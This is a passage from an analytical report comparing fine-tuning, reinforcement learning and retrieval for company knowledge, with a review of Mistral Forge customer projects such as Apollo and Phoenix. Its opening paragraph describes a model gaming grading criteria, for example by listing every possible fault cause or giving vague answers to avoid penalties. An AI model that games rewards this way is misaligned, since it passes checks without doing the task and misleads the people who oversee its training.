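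But a model can game criteria too. If one of them is "mentions the correct cause of the fault", the model can meet it by listing every possible cause. The pump maker could add a penalty for each wrong cause, but the model might then give answers too vague to be wrong. Engineers would have to keep reading samples of the answers throughout training to catch new exploits, so automatic scoring would save much less labour than intended.

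### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same questions in mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, using different settings, and tested each copy on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities. The SFT models lost much more, most of all in mathematics.

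Forgetting closely tracked how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and p(y) is the probability after. Suppose the model answers a question with "Replace the rear seal" 60% of the time, "Change the rear seal" 29%, "Fit a new rear seal" 1% and something wrong 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards all three correct wordings. If it cuts wrong answers to 1% and raises each correct wording in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.14. SFT on an engineer's preferred "Fit a new rear seal" might raise that wording to 97% and leave 1% for each of the other two wordings and 1% for wrong answers. The model would also be right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence would be 3.6.

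The advantage therefore comes from training on answers the model already tends to give, which SFT can also do. In a small test with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The pump maker could apply this cheaply by having the model write several answers to each question and training it on the ones the company's engineers approve, instead of on answers the engineers write. That works only if the model is sometimes right and the company doesn't insist on its own wording.

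The language experiments used one small model and fairly short tasks. Magistral offers some support at a larger scale, since its scores for function calling and instruction following held steady, but Mistral didn't compare them with an SFT model's scores. Neither project tested whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after tuning, which can weaken such safeguards.

### Do fine-tuning APIs stop at the proof of concept?

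Salamanca's claim is too broad. The VentureBeat article that quotes her also says fine-tuning through an API works well for "many production use cases". According to OpenAI, thousands of organizations trained hundreds of thousands of models through the API it opened in August 2023. This shows wide use, but not how many of the models went into service. The phospho example is also inconclusive, because although its tuned classifier was accurate enough to be useful, phospho described the chatbot as an experimental playground.

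The market has moved in her direction. Mistral no longer supports its own fine-tuning API, and OpenAI has restricted its self-service fine-tuning. A customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email saying that active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. But the two companies may have pulled back because fine-tuning earned too little, or because better general models made it less necessary, and the second reason would also count against Forge.

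Her claim holds up better for certain kinds of work. An API with two settings can't run the pump maker's copy of its ordering system, penalize a dangerous answer or mix in general text to prevent forgetting. A company may well need reinforcement learning if its model has to complete long tasks with the company's own tools or write in a private programming language, as in a hedge-fund project that Salamanca described. Reinforcement learning is also available outside Forge. In Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, the customer writes the training procedure, using SFT or reinforcement learning, and Together AI runs the hardware.

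For sorting messages, filling in forms or answering in a house style, Forge's SFT would minimize the same loss as a fine-tuning API, given the same examples. Mistral's scientists might choose better examples and settings, but the method would be no more advanced. If the model fails because it lacks the facts about code 93, switching from the API to Forge's SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning will not supply them. The company would have to add them through continued pre-training or put the right page in the model's input.

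## How does retrieval compare with training as a way to supply company knowledge?

Retrieval is the default for companies that need answers about documents the model's developer did not train on, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Forge can improve on retrieval only if training on those documents fails less often.

### From documents to an answer

Before it answers any questions, a RAG system extracts the text of the documents, cuts it into passages called chunks, and stores the chunks in an index. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (Chong, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about personnel rules, purchasing and travel. Its chunks are 512 tokens long, and each repeats the last 64 tokens of the one before, so a short sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. A pump manual of 100,000 tokens would become about 220 chunks.

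When a technician asks a question, the system can look for matching chunks in two ways. The first is keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, which ranks chunks higher if they contain the rarer words in the question. A word's weight is roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of a million chunks, "pump" might appear in half and have a weight of about 0.7, while a part number that appears in only three would have a weight of about 12.7.

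Vector search compares meanings. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, 768 of them in Chong's system, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system converts the question in the same way and calculates how closely the two lists match:

similarity = Σ qᵢcᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²)

Here qᵢ and cᵢ are the numbers at position i in the lists for the question and the chunk. For example, with two numbers per list, a question with the list (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a chunk with (0.6, 0.8), and of 0 to a chunk with (−0.6, 0.8). Vector search can match "the seal is weeping" with a report about a slow leak, which keyword search would miss. But it may confuse code 47 with code 41, because the sentences around them are almost the same.

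Many systems combine the results of both searches and rerank them. A reranker is a model that processes the question together with each candidate chunk, which is slower but usually more accurate. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a reranker to choose eight of the 128 best chunks from vector search. After reranking, the program adds the chosen chunks to the language model's input, and the language model writes an answer and cites the chunks that support it.

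### Where retrieval goes wrong

Errors can start when the text is extracted. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that conversion errors made exact-text search materially worse on text from PDF files. If the converter turns "E-47" into "E- 47", a search for the code can miss the page.

Cutting documents into chunks removes context. A chunk may contain the sentence "Inspect the seal every 4,000 hours" without the heading that names the pump. A question can also need several sections that look unrelated. Chong's example is a question about all types of leave, when annual, sick and home leave each have their own section. He indexes the headings as well as the chunks, and loads the full pages under any heading that matches. This improved the quality of answers by a small but statistically significant amount, and these pages supplied 20% of the citations. People had checked the reference answers for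 errors, but the same system had generated them with all its features switched on, which may have favoured the new feature.

Search often misses the right chunk. *Data Quality over Capacity* (Figuerola Hurtado, 2026) tested BM25, a keyword search method, on a collection of 15 documents. BM25 ranked the right chunk first for 53% of questions and among the top five for 86%.

The results are much worse when an answer depends on several documents. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. The ten best chunks from vector search contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Simple probability explains much of such a gap. If a search has an independent 60% chance of finding each of three needed chunks, it has a 94% chance of finding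 at least one but only a 22% chance of finding all three. The team used neither keyword search nor a reranker, and a system with both would probably miss fewer facts.

The model can get the answer wrong even with the right chunk. When Figuerola Hurtado put the correct chunk directly in the input, a small version of Google's Gemma answered only 65.6% of questions correctly. His scoring program favoured short answers close to the reference wording, so the true figure is probably higher. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model tends to repeat its contents, but it may also refuse to answer. In another of Banerjee's tests, on research papers, models refused 24% to 40% of answerable questions when given retrieved passages, compared with 13% to 18% when given the full papers.

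Citations make an answer easier to check, but they can be incomplete. Banerjee and colleagues hid two relevant lines in long texts and asked models to cite both. GPT-5 cited each line at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main line 65% of the time and the supporting line 21%. A technician who checks only the cited lines could miss part of what an answer is based on.

### Agents that search repeatedly

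A system can let the model choose what to look for next instead of searching only once. Mistral's *Agentic Search* (2026) describes a product that gives the model five tools. One searches the index, three are for opening a document, moving around in it and reading parts of it, and the fifth, "grep", finds an exact string of characters.

In Mistral's example, the model had to find total US defence spending for the calendar year 1953. The first search returned monthly bulletins that each covered only part of the year. When limited to that one search, the model had figures only for January to June and could not finish. With the new tools, it searched again for a bulletin from early 1954, opened the page with all twelve months and added up the figures.

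Mistral compared the approaches on 150 questions about company filings (FinanceBench) and 133 about scanned US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA Pro). The table shows the results for GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. The middle row is calculated from the gains Mistral reported.

| Method | FinanceBench | OfficeQA Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 26.7% | 6.3% |
| Repeated searches | 79.3% | 43.6% |
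| Repeated searches and tools for use inside documents | 86.0% | 51.9% |

These gains are large, but Mistral measured them against a weak baseline that used default settings. Han's team, using a reranker and a single round of retrieval, got 48% and 59% on FinanceBench from two models with only 8 billion weights each. The two projects prepared and graded the test differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a company with a well-built RAG system should expect a smaller improvement than Mistral's threefold one.

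Results also depend on the model. Mistral's figures imply that its own Medium 3.5, with the same tools, reached only about 29% on OfficeQA Pro.

Repeated searching takes time. With all five tools, Mistral's system took an average of 71 seconds to answer a FinanceBench question, and a tenth of the questions took more than about two and a half minutes. Chong found that answers took an average of 177 seconds when the system checked each one for gaps and searched again. Mistral recommends a single search for short, clean documents and predictable questions. A single search is enough for a technician who wants the meaning of code 47, while an engineer who wants to know why seals failed at six sites could use an agent.

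Some agents don't use vector search. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes one that lists the files in a folder, writes a text-search command, examines the results and repeats until it has an answer. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared exact-text search with vector search over chat histories. Exact-text search was more accurate for every combination of model and agent software when the results went straight into the model's input. Many of the answers in that test appeared word for word in the chats, as fault codes and part numbers do in repair reports. According to the paper, vector search may do better on material that people paraphrase.

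### Putting whole documents in the input

Some models now accept inputs of a million tokens or more, enough for several long manuals. A company can therefore load whole documents instead of choosing chunks, but it still has to search for the right ones first. The archive of 10 million documents in the earlier example has 6.7 billion tokens, 6,700 times what a million-token input can hold.

Models seem to answer better when given whole documents rather than retrieved passages. Banerjee's team asked five models questions, each about one of eleven research papers, and gave them either all eleven papers or only the best-matching paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.70 with the full papers and 0.57 with the better of two retrieval methods. All five models did better with the full papers, but there were only 38 answerable questions, so the smallest gap, 0.05, is equivalent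 to about two questions.

GPT-5 answered 86% of the news questions correctly with a long input and 60% with ten retrieved chunks. The comparison favoured the long input, because the researchers made sure it contained every article needed, while the retrieval system had to find them among 609. The gap therefore mostly reflects the accuracy lost when retrieval misses needed articles.

*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites research in which models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information near either end. It also notes that studies comparing long inputs with retrieval have reached contradictory conclusions, although retrieval usually costs less.

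A system can also choose between retrieval and the full document for each question. Self-Route tries retrieval first and switches to the full document if the model's output indicates that it cannot answer. It does not switch if the model gives a confident wrong answer instead. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) proposes choosing in advance, based on the question and the type of document. On financial documents, this made the right choice 78% of the time, compared with 54% for Self-Route.

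### A maintenance limit that changed last week

Suppose the pump maker's manual says to inspect the rear seal of a Series 9 pump every 4,000 operating hours. Last week, after several failures, the engineers issued a bulletin that shortens the interval to 3,000. A technician has a pump that has run for 3,400 hours since its last inspection and asks whether the seal is due for inspection.

**A general model with RAG** can correctly answer that the inspection is 400 hours overdue, and cite the bulletin, as soon as the bulletin is in the index. But the old manual may still be in the index, perhaps in forty copies that fill the top ten results. If chunks from both documents reach the model, it needs their dates to tell which one applies. The company therefore has to remove or label old versions and update the index promptly. According to Mistral's *Introducing Search Toolkit* (2026), agents can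 also bypass the index and fetch current data directly from the source system, such as a maintenance database.

**A model trained last month** will probably answer that the seal has 600 hours left. Training it again on the bulletin may not help much, because thousands of older reports mention 4,000 hours and the bulletin mentions 3,000 only once. Technicians would keep getting the old limit until the engineers corrected the training data and trained a new version.

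**A trained model that also retrieves** has the new limit in its input and the old one in its weights. A general model has no such conflict, because it never learned the company's old limit. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChipLingo*, measured how training affects a model's use of documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on more than 200,000 pages about chip-design software, then asked it questions with no document, a correct one or an irrelevant one:

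| Stage of training | No document | Correct document | Irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| After continued pre-training | 48.2% | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 52.1% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| After training with retrieved documents | 59.7% | 64.8% | 57.4% |

After continued pre-training, the model scored 48.2% without a document and lower with a correct one. An irrelevant document lowered the score by almost the same amount, so perhaps any extra text in the input disrupted the model. The researchers suggest that the model relied on what it had learned and ignored the document, but ignoring it would have left the score unchanged.

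The team repaired the damage with examples that included relevant, irrelevant or incomplete documents, each paired with the right answer. The pump maker would need such examples too, and should include some in which a new bulletin contradicts an old manual. Banerjee's team found that such conflicts can cause errors even in models without company training. When a text contradicted common knowledge, the share of correct answers fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2, and from 28% to 8% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

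### Experiments that compare retrieval with training

Early comparisons favoured retrieval. In 2023 Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval supplied new facts more effectively than continued pre-training, although training on varied paraphrases helped. In 2024 Balaguer and colleagues tested fine-tuning and retrieval on questions about agriculture and found that their gains were cumulative.

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, compared retrieval with training using 468 questions about 117 news articles newer than their model, Llama 2 7B. Keyword search that returned the single best article worked almost as well as giving the model the correct article every time, but returning five chunks instead worked much worse. Plain continued pre-training helped only modestly, and training on many rewritten versions of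 each article helped more. On tests unrelated to the news, retrieval often lowered scores more than training did, perhaps because irrelevant articles in the input interfered with the model's answers.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found supervised fine-tuning more accurate than retrieval. The study tested three older models on more than 10,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, written for the study, about events of 2024. Mistral 7B answered 27.6% correctly without help, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Continued pre-training raised this to 32.0%, retrieval to 65.4% and supervised fine-tuning to 81.3%.

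That result is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning teaches facts. The team trained the model on similar questions about the same collection of events and added a component that only picks one of four options, so the model may have learned to spot which option looks right. The test also put continued pre-training at a disadvantage, because the team used small LoRA adapters, which don't absorb large amounts of text well.

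Han's experiment is the strongest evidence for training. It includes the same 265 articles and short books as the EntiGraph experiment described earlier, in which retrieval alone beat training alone. Han's team wrote synthetic documents as before but mixed them in equal parts with synthetic questions and explained answers. They also had the generating model focus each document on a particular question, which made the documents more varied. They trained two models with 8 billion weights and compared them with the untrained versions using retrieval:

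| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and short books | Llama 3.1 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Patient records | Llama 3.1 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six cases, by 1.6 points on average across all six. Combining the two beat retrieval alone in every case, by 5.9 points on average. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, since FinanceBench has only 150 questions and the patient-record test has 400. The retrieval system searched only once, and Mistral's results suggest that repeated searching can improve FinanceBench scores by far more than 5.9 points.

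For the articles and short books, Han and colleagues estimated that an 8-billion-weight model must train on 142 synthetic tokens for every original token to match retrieval, and a 14-billion-weight model on 102. Like EntiGraph, the method therefore suits a selection of important manuals better than a whole archive.

Figuerola Hurtado reports an even larger advantage for training. His LoRA adapter, trained on questions and answers about 15 documents, answered 84.2% of new questions correctly without being given any document text, compared with 58.9% for the untrained model with retrieval. However, the adapter had been trained on other wordings of the same questions, and the scoring favoured its short answers. Training was also less accurate on a collection of 99 documents, where a larger adapter scored 61.6%, or 68.4% after he rewrote some of the training answers. He did not test retrieval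 on that collection.

### When specialist models fail to beat general ones

A company could train a specialist model and find that a general one does just as well. Medicine offers the most evidence, because developers have released many medical versions of general models.

*MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusions of medical research reviews. When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, Google's MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma, the general model it is based on. When both had the underlying studies in their input, their performance did not differ significantly. The paper concludes that good retrieval may be a better investment than specialist training for this kind of work.

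The advantage can also shrink as models get larger. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the 4-billion-weight MedGemma beat the matching Gemma in most medical specialties, but the 27-billion-weight version had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology.

Newer general models can also outperform older specialist models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average score of all. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that MediChat-LLaMA 3, a medical model, scored 0.59 on a diagnosis test, while the general Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.80. It suggests that the medical model may have lost some of its general reasoning skills.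 *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because the medical models were built on outdated base models.

*Medmarks* (2026), by contrast, tested six recent medical models and found that specialist training improved results on most of its datasets. It excluded older medical models because their base models were outdated, and this exclusion may explain much of the disagreement with *BRIDGE*. Medical training can help, but the benefit may not last once better general models appear.

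The medical results may understate what training on private data can do. General models have already learned a lot of medicine from public text, but they have not learned the pump maker's repair reports. The chip-design experiment is a little closer to a company's situation because it included engineers' own questions and answers. Training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 36.3% to 70.0%, but GPT-5.4 scored 72.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.1% on the same test without that training.

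### Facts to look up and skills to learn

Salamanca's claim that an MCP server would not solve some customers' problems fits the projects she described: an internal programming language at Ericsson, hedge funds' private languages for financial models, and the damaged manuscripts.

These are mostly problems of skill, whereas the inspection limit for a Series 9 pump is a fact that a model can report if it has the right page. Suppose the pump maker also programs its controllers in its own language. Writing a 200-line program requires many grammar rules at once, along with habits that the company's programmers follow but never wrote down. If a program depends on 30 rules and search finds each of them 95% of the time, it finds all 30 only about 21% of the time. Training on thousands of working programs can teach both the rules and the habits. The manuscripts are an even clearer case, because no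 document contains the missing words and the model has to infer them from patterns in the surviving text.

Han's experiment offers some evidence that a model can learn facts and skills separately. Adding questions and answers about patient records to the training data helped a model learn the contents of unrelated stories. The medical questions contained no facts about the stories, so the model must have gained a more general skill from them, probably how to recall and use what it had learned. Questions about the stories themselves helped more, since they also contained facts about the stories.

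But a skill does not always require training. A 300-page reference manual for the controller language might have about 150,000 tokens, which fits in a long input. An agent could also run its program and use the error messages to fix mistakes. In March 2026, Futurum said comparisons with retrieval were something to watch for over the following two quarters, but Mistral has not published a test of a Forge-trained model against a strong general model given help such as a manual and error messages.

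*Own Your Intelligence*, a newsletter article about Forge, argues that agents need company knowledge in their weights because each search during a long task can return the wrong document. These errors do compound, so a task with 12 steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 54% of the time. But the same calculation applies to a model that produces the right rule from its weights 95% of the time, and when the rule is wrong, the agent or a person has no source to check it against.

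Mistral treats retrieval and training as complements. It sells Forge alongside Studio, which offers agents that connect to a company's data and systems. In the documentation for *Search Toolkit*, its open-source software for building search systems, Mistral writes that "to ground their answers in your documents, you need a retrieval pipeline". It also advertises that Agentic Search needs no fine-tuning and improves as models get better. Retrieval is therefore the natural choice for the pump maker's inspection limits and fault codes, while the controller language is a better candidate for Forge.

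## What have Forge's customers built, and what do the results show?

Mistral and its customers have described five Forge projects in some detail. They have published test scores for two, both in papers that Mistral employees co-wrote. Only one of those papers compares its model with leading closed models and with an earlier, lighter fine-tune. Neither Mistral nor its customers have published a comparison with retrieval for any of the five projects, or confirmed that any of the models started from random weights, although DSO's may have.

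| Project | Starting point | Published scores | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian Academy of Sciences: Apollo, for damaged Greek texts | Mistral Small (24 billion weights) | Yes | Earlier specialist models, general models, human experts |
| HTX: Phoenix, for public safety in Singapore | Mistral Medium 3.1 (123 billion weights) | Yes | Open-weight general models; its own base on some tests |
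| DSO: a multilingual model for defence | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Ericsson: translating old code | Codestral | No | Not stated |
| A hedge fund: work in a private language | Not stated | No | Not stated |

These five are a small sample, since Mistral AI's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* reports more than 100 custom models in production. The sample is probably also skewed towards successes, because neither Mistral nor its customers have much reason to publicize a failure.

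### Apollo: filling gaps in ancient Greek

Up to a million Greek papyri survive, and scholars have published only about 6% of them, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Many have holes, so editors must work out the missing letters from the surrounding words and similar documents. In autumn 2025 the Academy began a project with Mistral and the consultancy Reply to speed up this work. This is probably the manuscript project Salamanca described when Mistral launched Forge.

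To build the model described in *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) collected about 600 million words of Greek, from antiquity to 1900, along with transcriptions of papyri and stone inscriptions. They then used Forge to train an existing model, Mistral Small Base 2503.

The training task is called fill-in-the-middle. A program removes 1 to 25 characters from a passage and trains the model to write the missing part. The model is given the text after the gap and then the text before it, so it can use the words on both sides. The loss covers only the missing characters, so this is a form of fine-tuning. But no expert has to write examples, because the program makes them from plain text.

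The final run was small, at 10,000 steps of 65,536 tokens each, or about 655 million tokens. That is less than one pass over 600 million words. At the speed assumed earlier, it would take about 66 GPU-hours, or about eight hours on the project's eight H100 chips.

To test the model, the team hid text that had survived and counted how often the model's first suggestion was exactly right, which is called top-1 accuracy. About 69% of the gaps in the labelled test data are only one to three characters long, and experts can usually fill those without help. Suppose a model restores 80% of such gaps and 10% of longer ones. Its plain average is 58%, but if every length from 1 to 20 characters counts equally, its average is only about 20%. The team used the second kind of average for its main results. The table shows the scores on 200 gaps in everyday documents such as receipts and letters:

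| Model | Given the exact length of the gap | Not given the length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Cullhed's fine-tuned Llama | 14.7% | Cannot run |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.3% | 9.1% |

Apollo also scored higher on literary papyri (17.5% against 4.8% for Cullhed's model) and on inscriptions (24.8% against 17.8% for Ithaca, a specialist model).

This is the best published evidence for Mistral's argument that some problems need a trained model. Stronger general models have come out since, but they would have to triple Claude's score to match Apollo. However, the general models had no search tool, and papyrologists rely heavily on finding similar passages in other documents. Experts who tried Apollo noted that it handled standard formulas inconsistently, and the team plans to add retrieval to fix this. Retrieval might therefore help even with a task that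 seems to depend only on skill.

Apollo's lead is much smaller on real gaps that editors have already filled. On everyday papyri, its first suggestion matched the editor's in 63.0% of cases, compared with 55.5% for Cullhed's older model. The character error rate (the number of letters to insert, delete or change to match the editor's version, divided by that version's length) was 37.5% for Apollo and 38.2% for Cullhed's model. One likely reason is that editors mostly fill short gaps, which Cullhed's model also handles well.

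### What the experts thought of Apollo

Twenty specialists compared suggestions without knowing which model had made them. For everyday papyri, they preferred Apollo's suggestions in 59% of judgements and those from Cullhed's model in 14%, and the rest were ties.

McGovern and colleagues also report that Apollo did at least as well as human editors in 77% of cases. That figure includes the 63% of gaps where Apollo gave the same answer as the editor, which the team counted as successes. The experts judged only the cases where the two differed. They rated Apollo's answer as good or better in 36.7% of those cases, which adds about 14 points, and preferred the editor's version in 55%.

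The team then timed experts restoring 20 texts with and without Apollo. They saved an average of 1.3 minutes per text with it but were faster on only 11 of the 20, which could easily be chance. Mistral AI promises "Hours, not years" for deciphering and restoring inscriptions in *Austrian Academy of Sciences and Mistral* (2026). The experiment doesn't support this, since experts without Apollo typically needed only three minutes per text.

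The benefit to quality looks more promising. In one example, a tax receipt from the year 65 is missing the name of its issuer, Germanos, who also signed it. Three of the four experts without Apollo failed to restore the name, while both experts who had its suggestions succeeded. The paper gives a few such examples but no overall count.

Two of the team's experiments failed. In one, the team continued pre-training on modern Greek for 90,000 steps on 16 chips before fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 13.6% on everyday papyri, compared with 29.2% for the first version, which skipped this step. According to the team, fine-tuning needed such a high learning rate that it erased what the model had just learned. Simpler changes worked much better. The team trained on more long gaps, tripled the share of everyday papyri and gave the model hints about length, some of them deliberately wrong, which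 together raised the score to 45.6%. Most of the improvement came from the Academy's knowledge of what papyrologists need.

### Is Apollo better than a simple fine-tune?

Cullhed, a philologist at Uppsala University, had already fine-tuned a small general model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the same task using free software. His 2024 paper, *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, reports a character error rate of 14.9% and a top-1 accuracy of 73.5% for gaps of up to ten characters in papyri. These results contradict the suggestion that adapting existing models to such work requires something like Forge.

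At first sight, Cullhed's model even beats Apollo, which scored 60.3% on gaps of up to ten characters. But when the Apollo team ran Cullhed's model on its own test, the model scored 30.2%, less than half of what he had reported. The paper does not explain the drop, but there are several possible reasons:

- **Different texts.** Both teams used the same database of papyri, but each held out its own 5% for testing. Cullhed left out texts shorter than 90 characters. The Apollo team cut documents into passages of about 500 characters, which may have removed useful context.
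- **Use of the test set.** Cullhed kept training until scores on his test set stopped improving, so he chose the final version partly by its test results. On two unpublished papyri, the model's accuracy was 62.5% and 37.2%.
- **Different versions.** Cullhed's 73.5% belongs to a model labelled "Papy_1", while the Apollo team tested one labelled "Papy_2".

The error rates are even harder to compare. Cullhed measured his 14.9% on text he had hidden himself, so the right answers were known. Apollo's 37.5% comes from real gaps, where the reference is an editor's guess and a different answer may be just as good.

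Even a fair test of the two finished models wouldn't show what Forge contributed. Apollo has three times as many weights as Cullhed's model and was trained on far more Greek with a different method, and any of these differences could explain its lead. A better test would be to fine-tune Llama on Apollo's data with free tools and compare the result with Apollo. McGovern and colleagues plan to release their weights, data and test code, so someone else could run this test.

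### Phoenix: Singapore's laws and languages in the weights

HTX wanted a model with knowledge of Singapore's laws, public agencies and languages that could run on a network with no internet connection. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray et al., 2026) describes the largest result so far. The team at HTX and Mistral started from a base checkpoint of Mistral Medium 3.1, so they used continued pre-training, a point that Mistral's word "pre-trained" had left unclear. *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium* (Giam, 2026), an article on HTX's website, mentions an earlier Phoenix model with 24 billion weights, which the team also built from a Mistral base.

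The main run used a trillion tokens, more than half of them in languages other than English, and included some of Mistral's original training data as replay. The team then used 250 billion tokens to extend the model to long documents, 16 billion for example conversations, 22 billion for material on Singapore and 5 billion for preference training. The main run alone would take about 510,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips at the speed assumed earlier. That is nearly 8,000 times as much as Apollo's final run, and more than the longest from-scratch run in the earlier table.

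The table compares Phoenix before and after the training on Singapore with the best of the general models that HTX tested:

| Test | Phoenix before | Finished Phoenix | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore government and policy | 83.7% | 92.7% | 80.1% (Qwen 3.5) |
| Singapore law | 76.7% | 86.4% | 61.4% (Qwen 3.5) |
| Public safety agencies | 85.0% | 90.8% | 88.9% (Nemotron 3 Super) |
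| Images of Singapore | 72.1% | 75.1% | 67.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Graduate-level science | – | 59.1% | 86.6% (Qwen 3.5) |
| Competition mathematics | – | 50.0% | 95.6% (Qwen 3.5) |
| Following instructions | – | 76.5% | 87.3% (Qwen 3.5) |

The model made large gains on law and policy without any documents to consult, which shows that training can put a large body of facts into a model's weights.

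It is less clear whether the main training run, on a trillion tokens, was necessary. Before the stage on Singapore, which was about 2% as long, Phoenix was only 3.6 points ahead of Qwen on government policy and was behind Nemotron on public safety. The team did not publish the base model's scores on the Singapore tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the main run added. The main run did help with languages. The score for English-to-Tamil translation, on a standard quality scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.7 for the base model to 36.8.

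Results also varied by agency. On questions about the police, Nemotron scored 91.5% without special training and Phoenix scored 91.0%. On questions about the prison service, Nemotron led by almost three points.

Phoenix is far behind Qwen in science and mathematics, although Giam describes its general reasoning as comparable to that of leading models worldwide. The gap seems to come mostly from the choice of base model, and probably not from the training on Singapore. After instruction tuning, Phoenix roughly matched its Mistral base on general knowledge and was slightly better at programming, though its score for mathematics with images fell from 73.8% to 66.1%.

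The tests have some weaknesses. HTX has acknowledged that it developed the public safety benchmark with Mistral. Phoenix's training data included questions and answers that other models had written from official documents, and the law test comes from the same kind of material. The team removed training text that shared word sequences with the tests, but this would not catch a reworded question.

The results also show little about private data. Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026) mentions refinement on HTX's proprietary data, but Ray and colleagues say that the written questions and answers were based on documents from public databases.

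### Did Phoenix need to do without retrieval?

Mistral and HTX both cite the isolated network as a reason to train knowledge into the model's weights. Isolation rules out web search, but HTX could still search an index of Singapore's laws kept on its own machines. HTX did not publish a test of this approach, even though retrieval is the obvious alternative for questions about written law.

One of the team's tests suggests that retrieval would help. The team asked Phoenix to reproduce passages of law word for word and measured how many words matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phoenix scored 0.62, better than similar open models. Ray and colleagues point out that even a small change of wording can alter what a law means, and a search system that finds the right section can copy it exactly.

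Giam writes that Phoenix tells users when it can't answer a question. In the team's tests, it declined 73.6% of the questions it should have declined, such as those that required live data, and tried to answer the rest. It rarely declined a question it could answer.

HTX has put Phoenix into its internal chatbot. Giam said the model had processed "millions of tokens" by June 2026, about six weeks after launch. At 2,000 tokens per question, five million tokens would be only 2,500 questions. HTX has not published figures on time saved or on how often officers had to correct the answers.

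### DSO: the likeliest case of training from scratch

DSO, Singapore's defence research organization, had trained its own models for years but had little experience with mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs. Mistral AI's *Building sovereign defense AI* describes how DSO and Mistral jointly developed a multilingual MoE model, using tools that Mistral later built into Forge. The training data included text obtained through AI Singapore, a national research programme.

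Mistral AI writes that DSO needed to train models "from scratch", and DSO's Hai Leong Chieu describes its strategy as training them "from the ground up". This model therefore plausibly started from random weights, but neither says so outright, and neither gives its size or the amount of training text.

According to Mistral AI, the model had "leading performance in its class" on tests of Southeast Asian languages and met DSO's requirements. The company gives no scores and doesn't name the tests or the competing models. One natural comparison is AI Singapore's model. Computer Weekly reports that AI Singapore built it by training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on more than 100 billion tokens of regional languages. If DSO did start from random weights, comparing the two models would help show whether the extra work produced a better model.

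Chieu especially valued what his staff learned from Mistral, because published research often lags behind what works in practice. DSO and Mistral have since begun a second project, on small reasoning models for autonomous systems. DSO's return is a good sign, but it doesn't show how well the first model works.

### Ericsson and the hedge fund

Ericsson wants to translate programs from an old internal language into a modern one. Salamanca told VentureBeat that such a migration took a year by hand and that each engineer needed six months to learn the job. She said the customized Codestral made the process faster and easier to scale, but she gave no figures and did not say whether Mistral had used continued pre-training, fine-tuning or both. Ericsson's own announcement of the partnership lists code translation as a goal. In May 2026, Mistral AI's *Ericsson applies advanced, customized AI to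 make networks smarter and more efficient* (2026) still described it as a target of "initial work".

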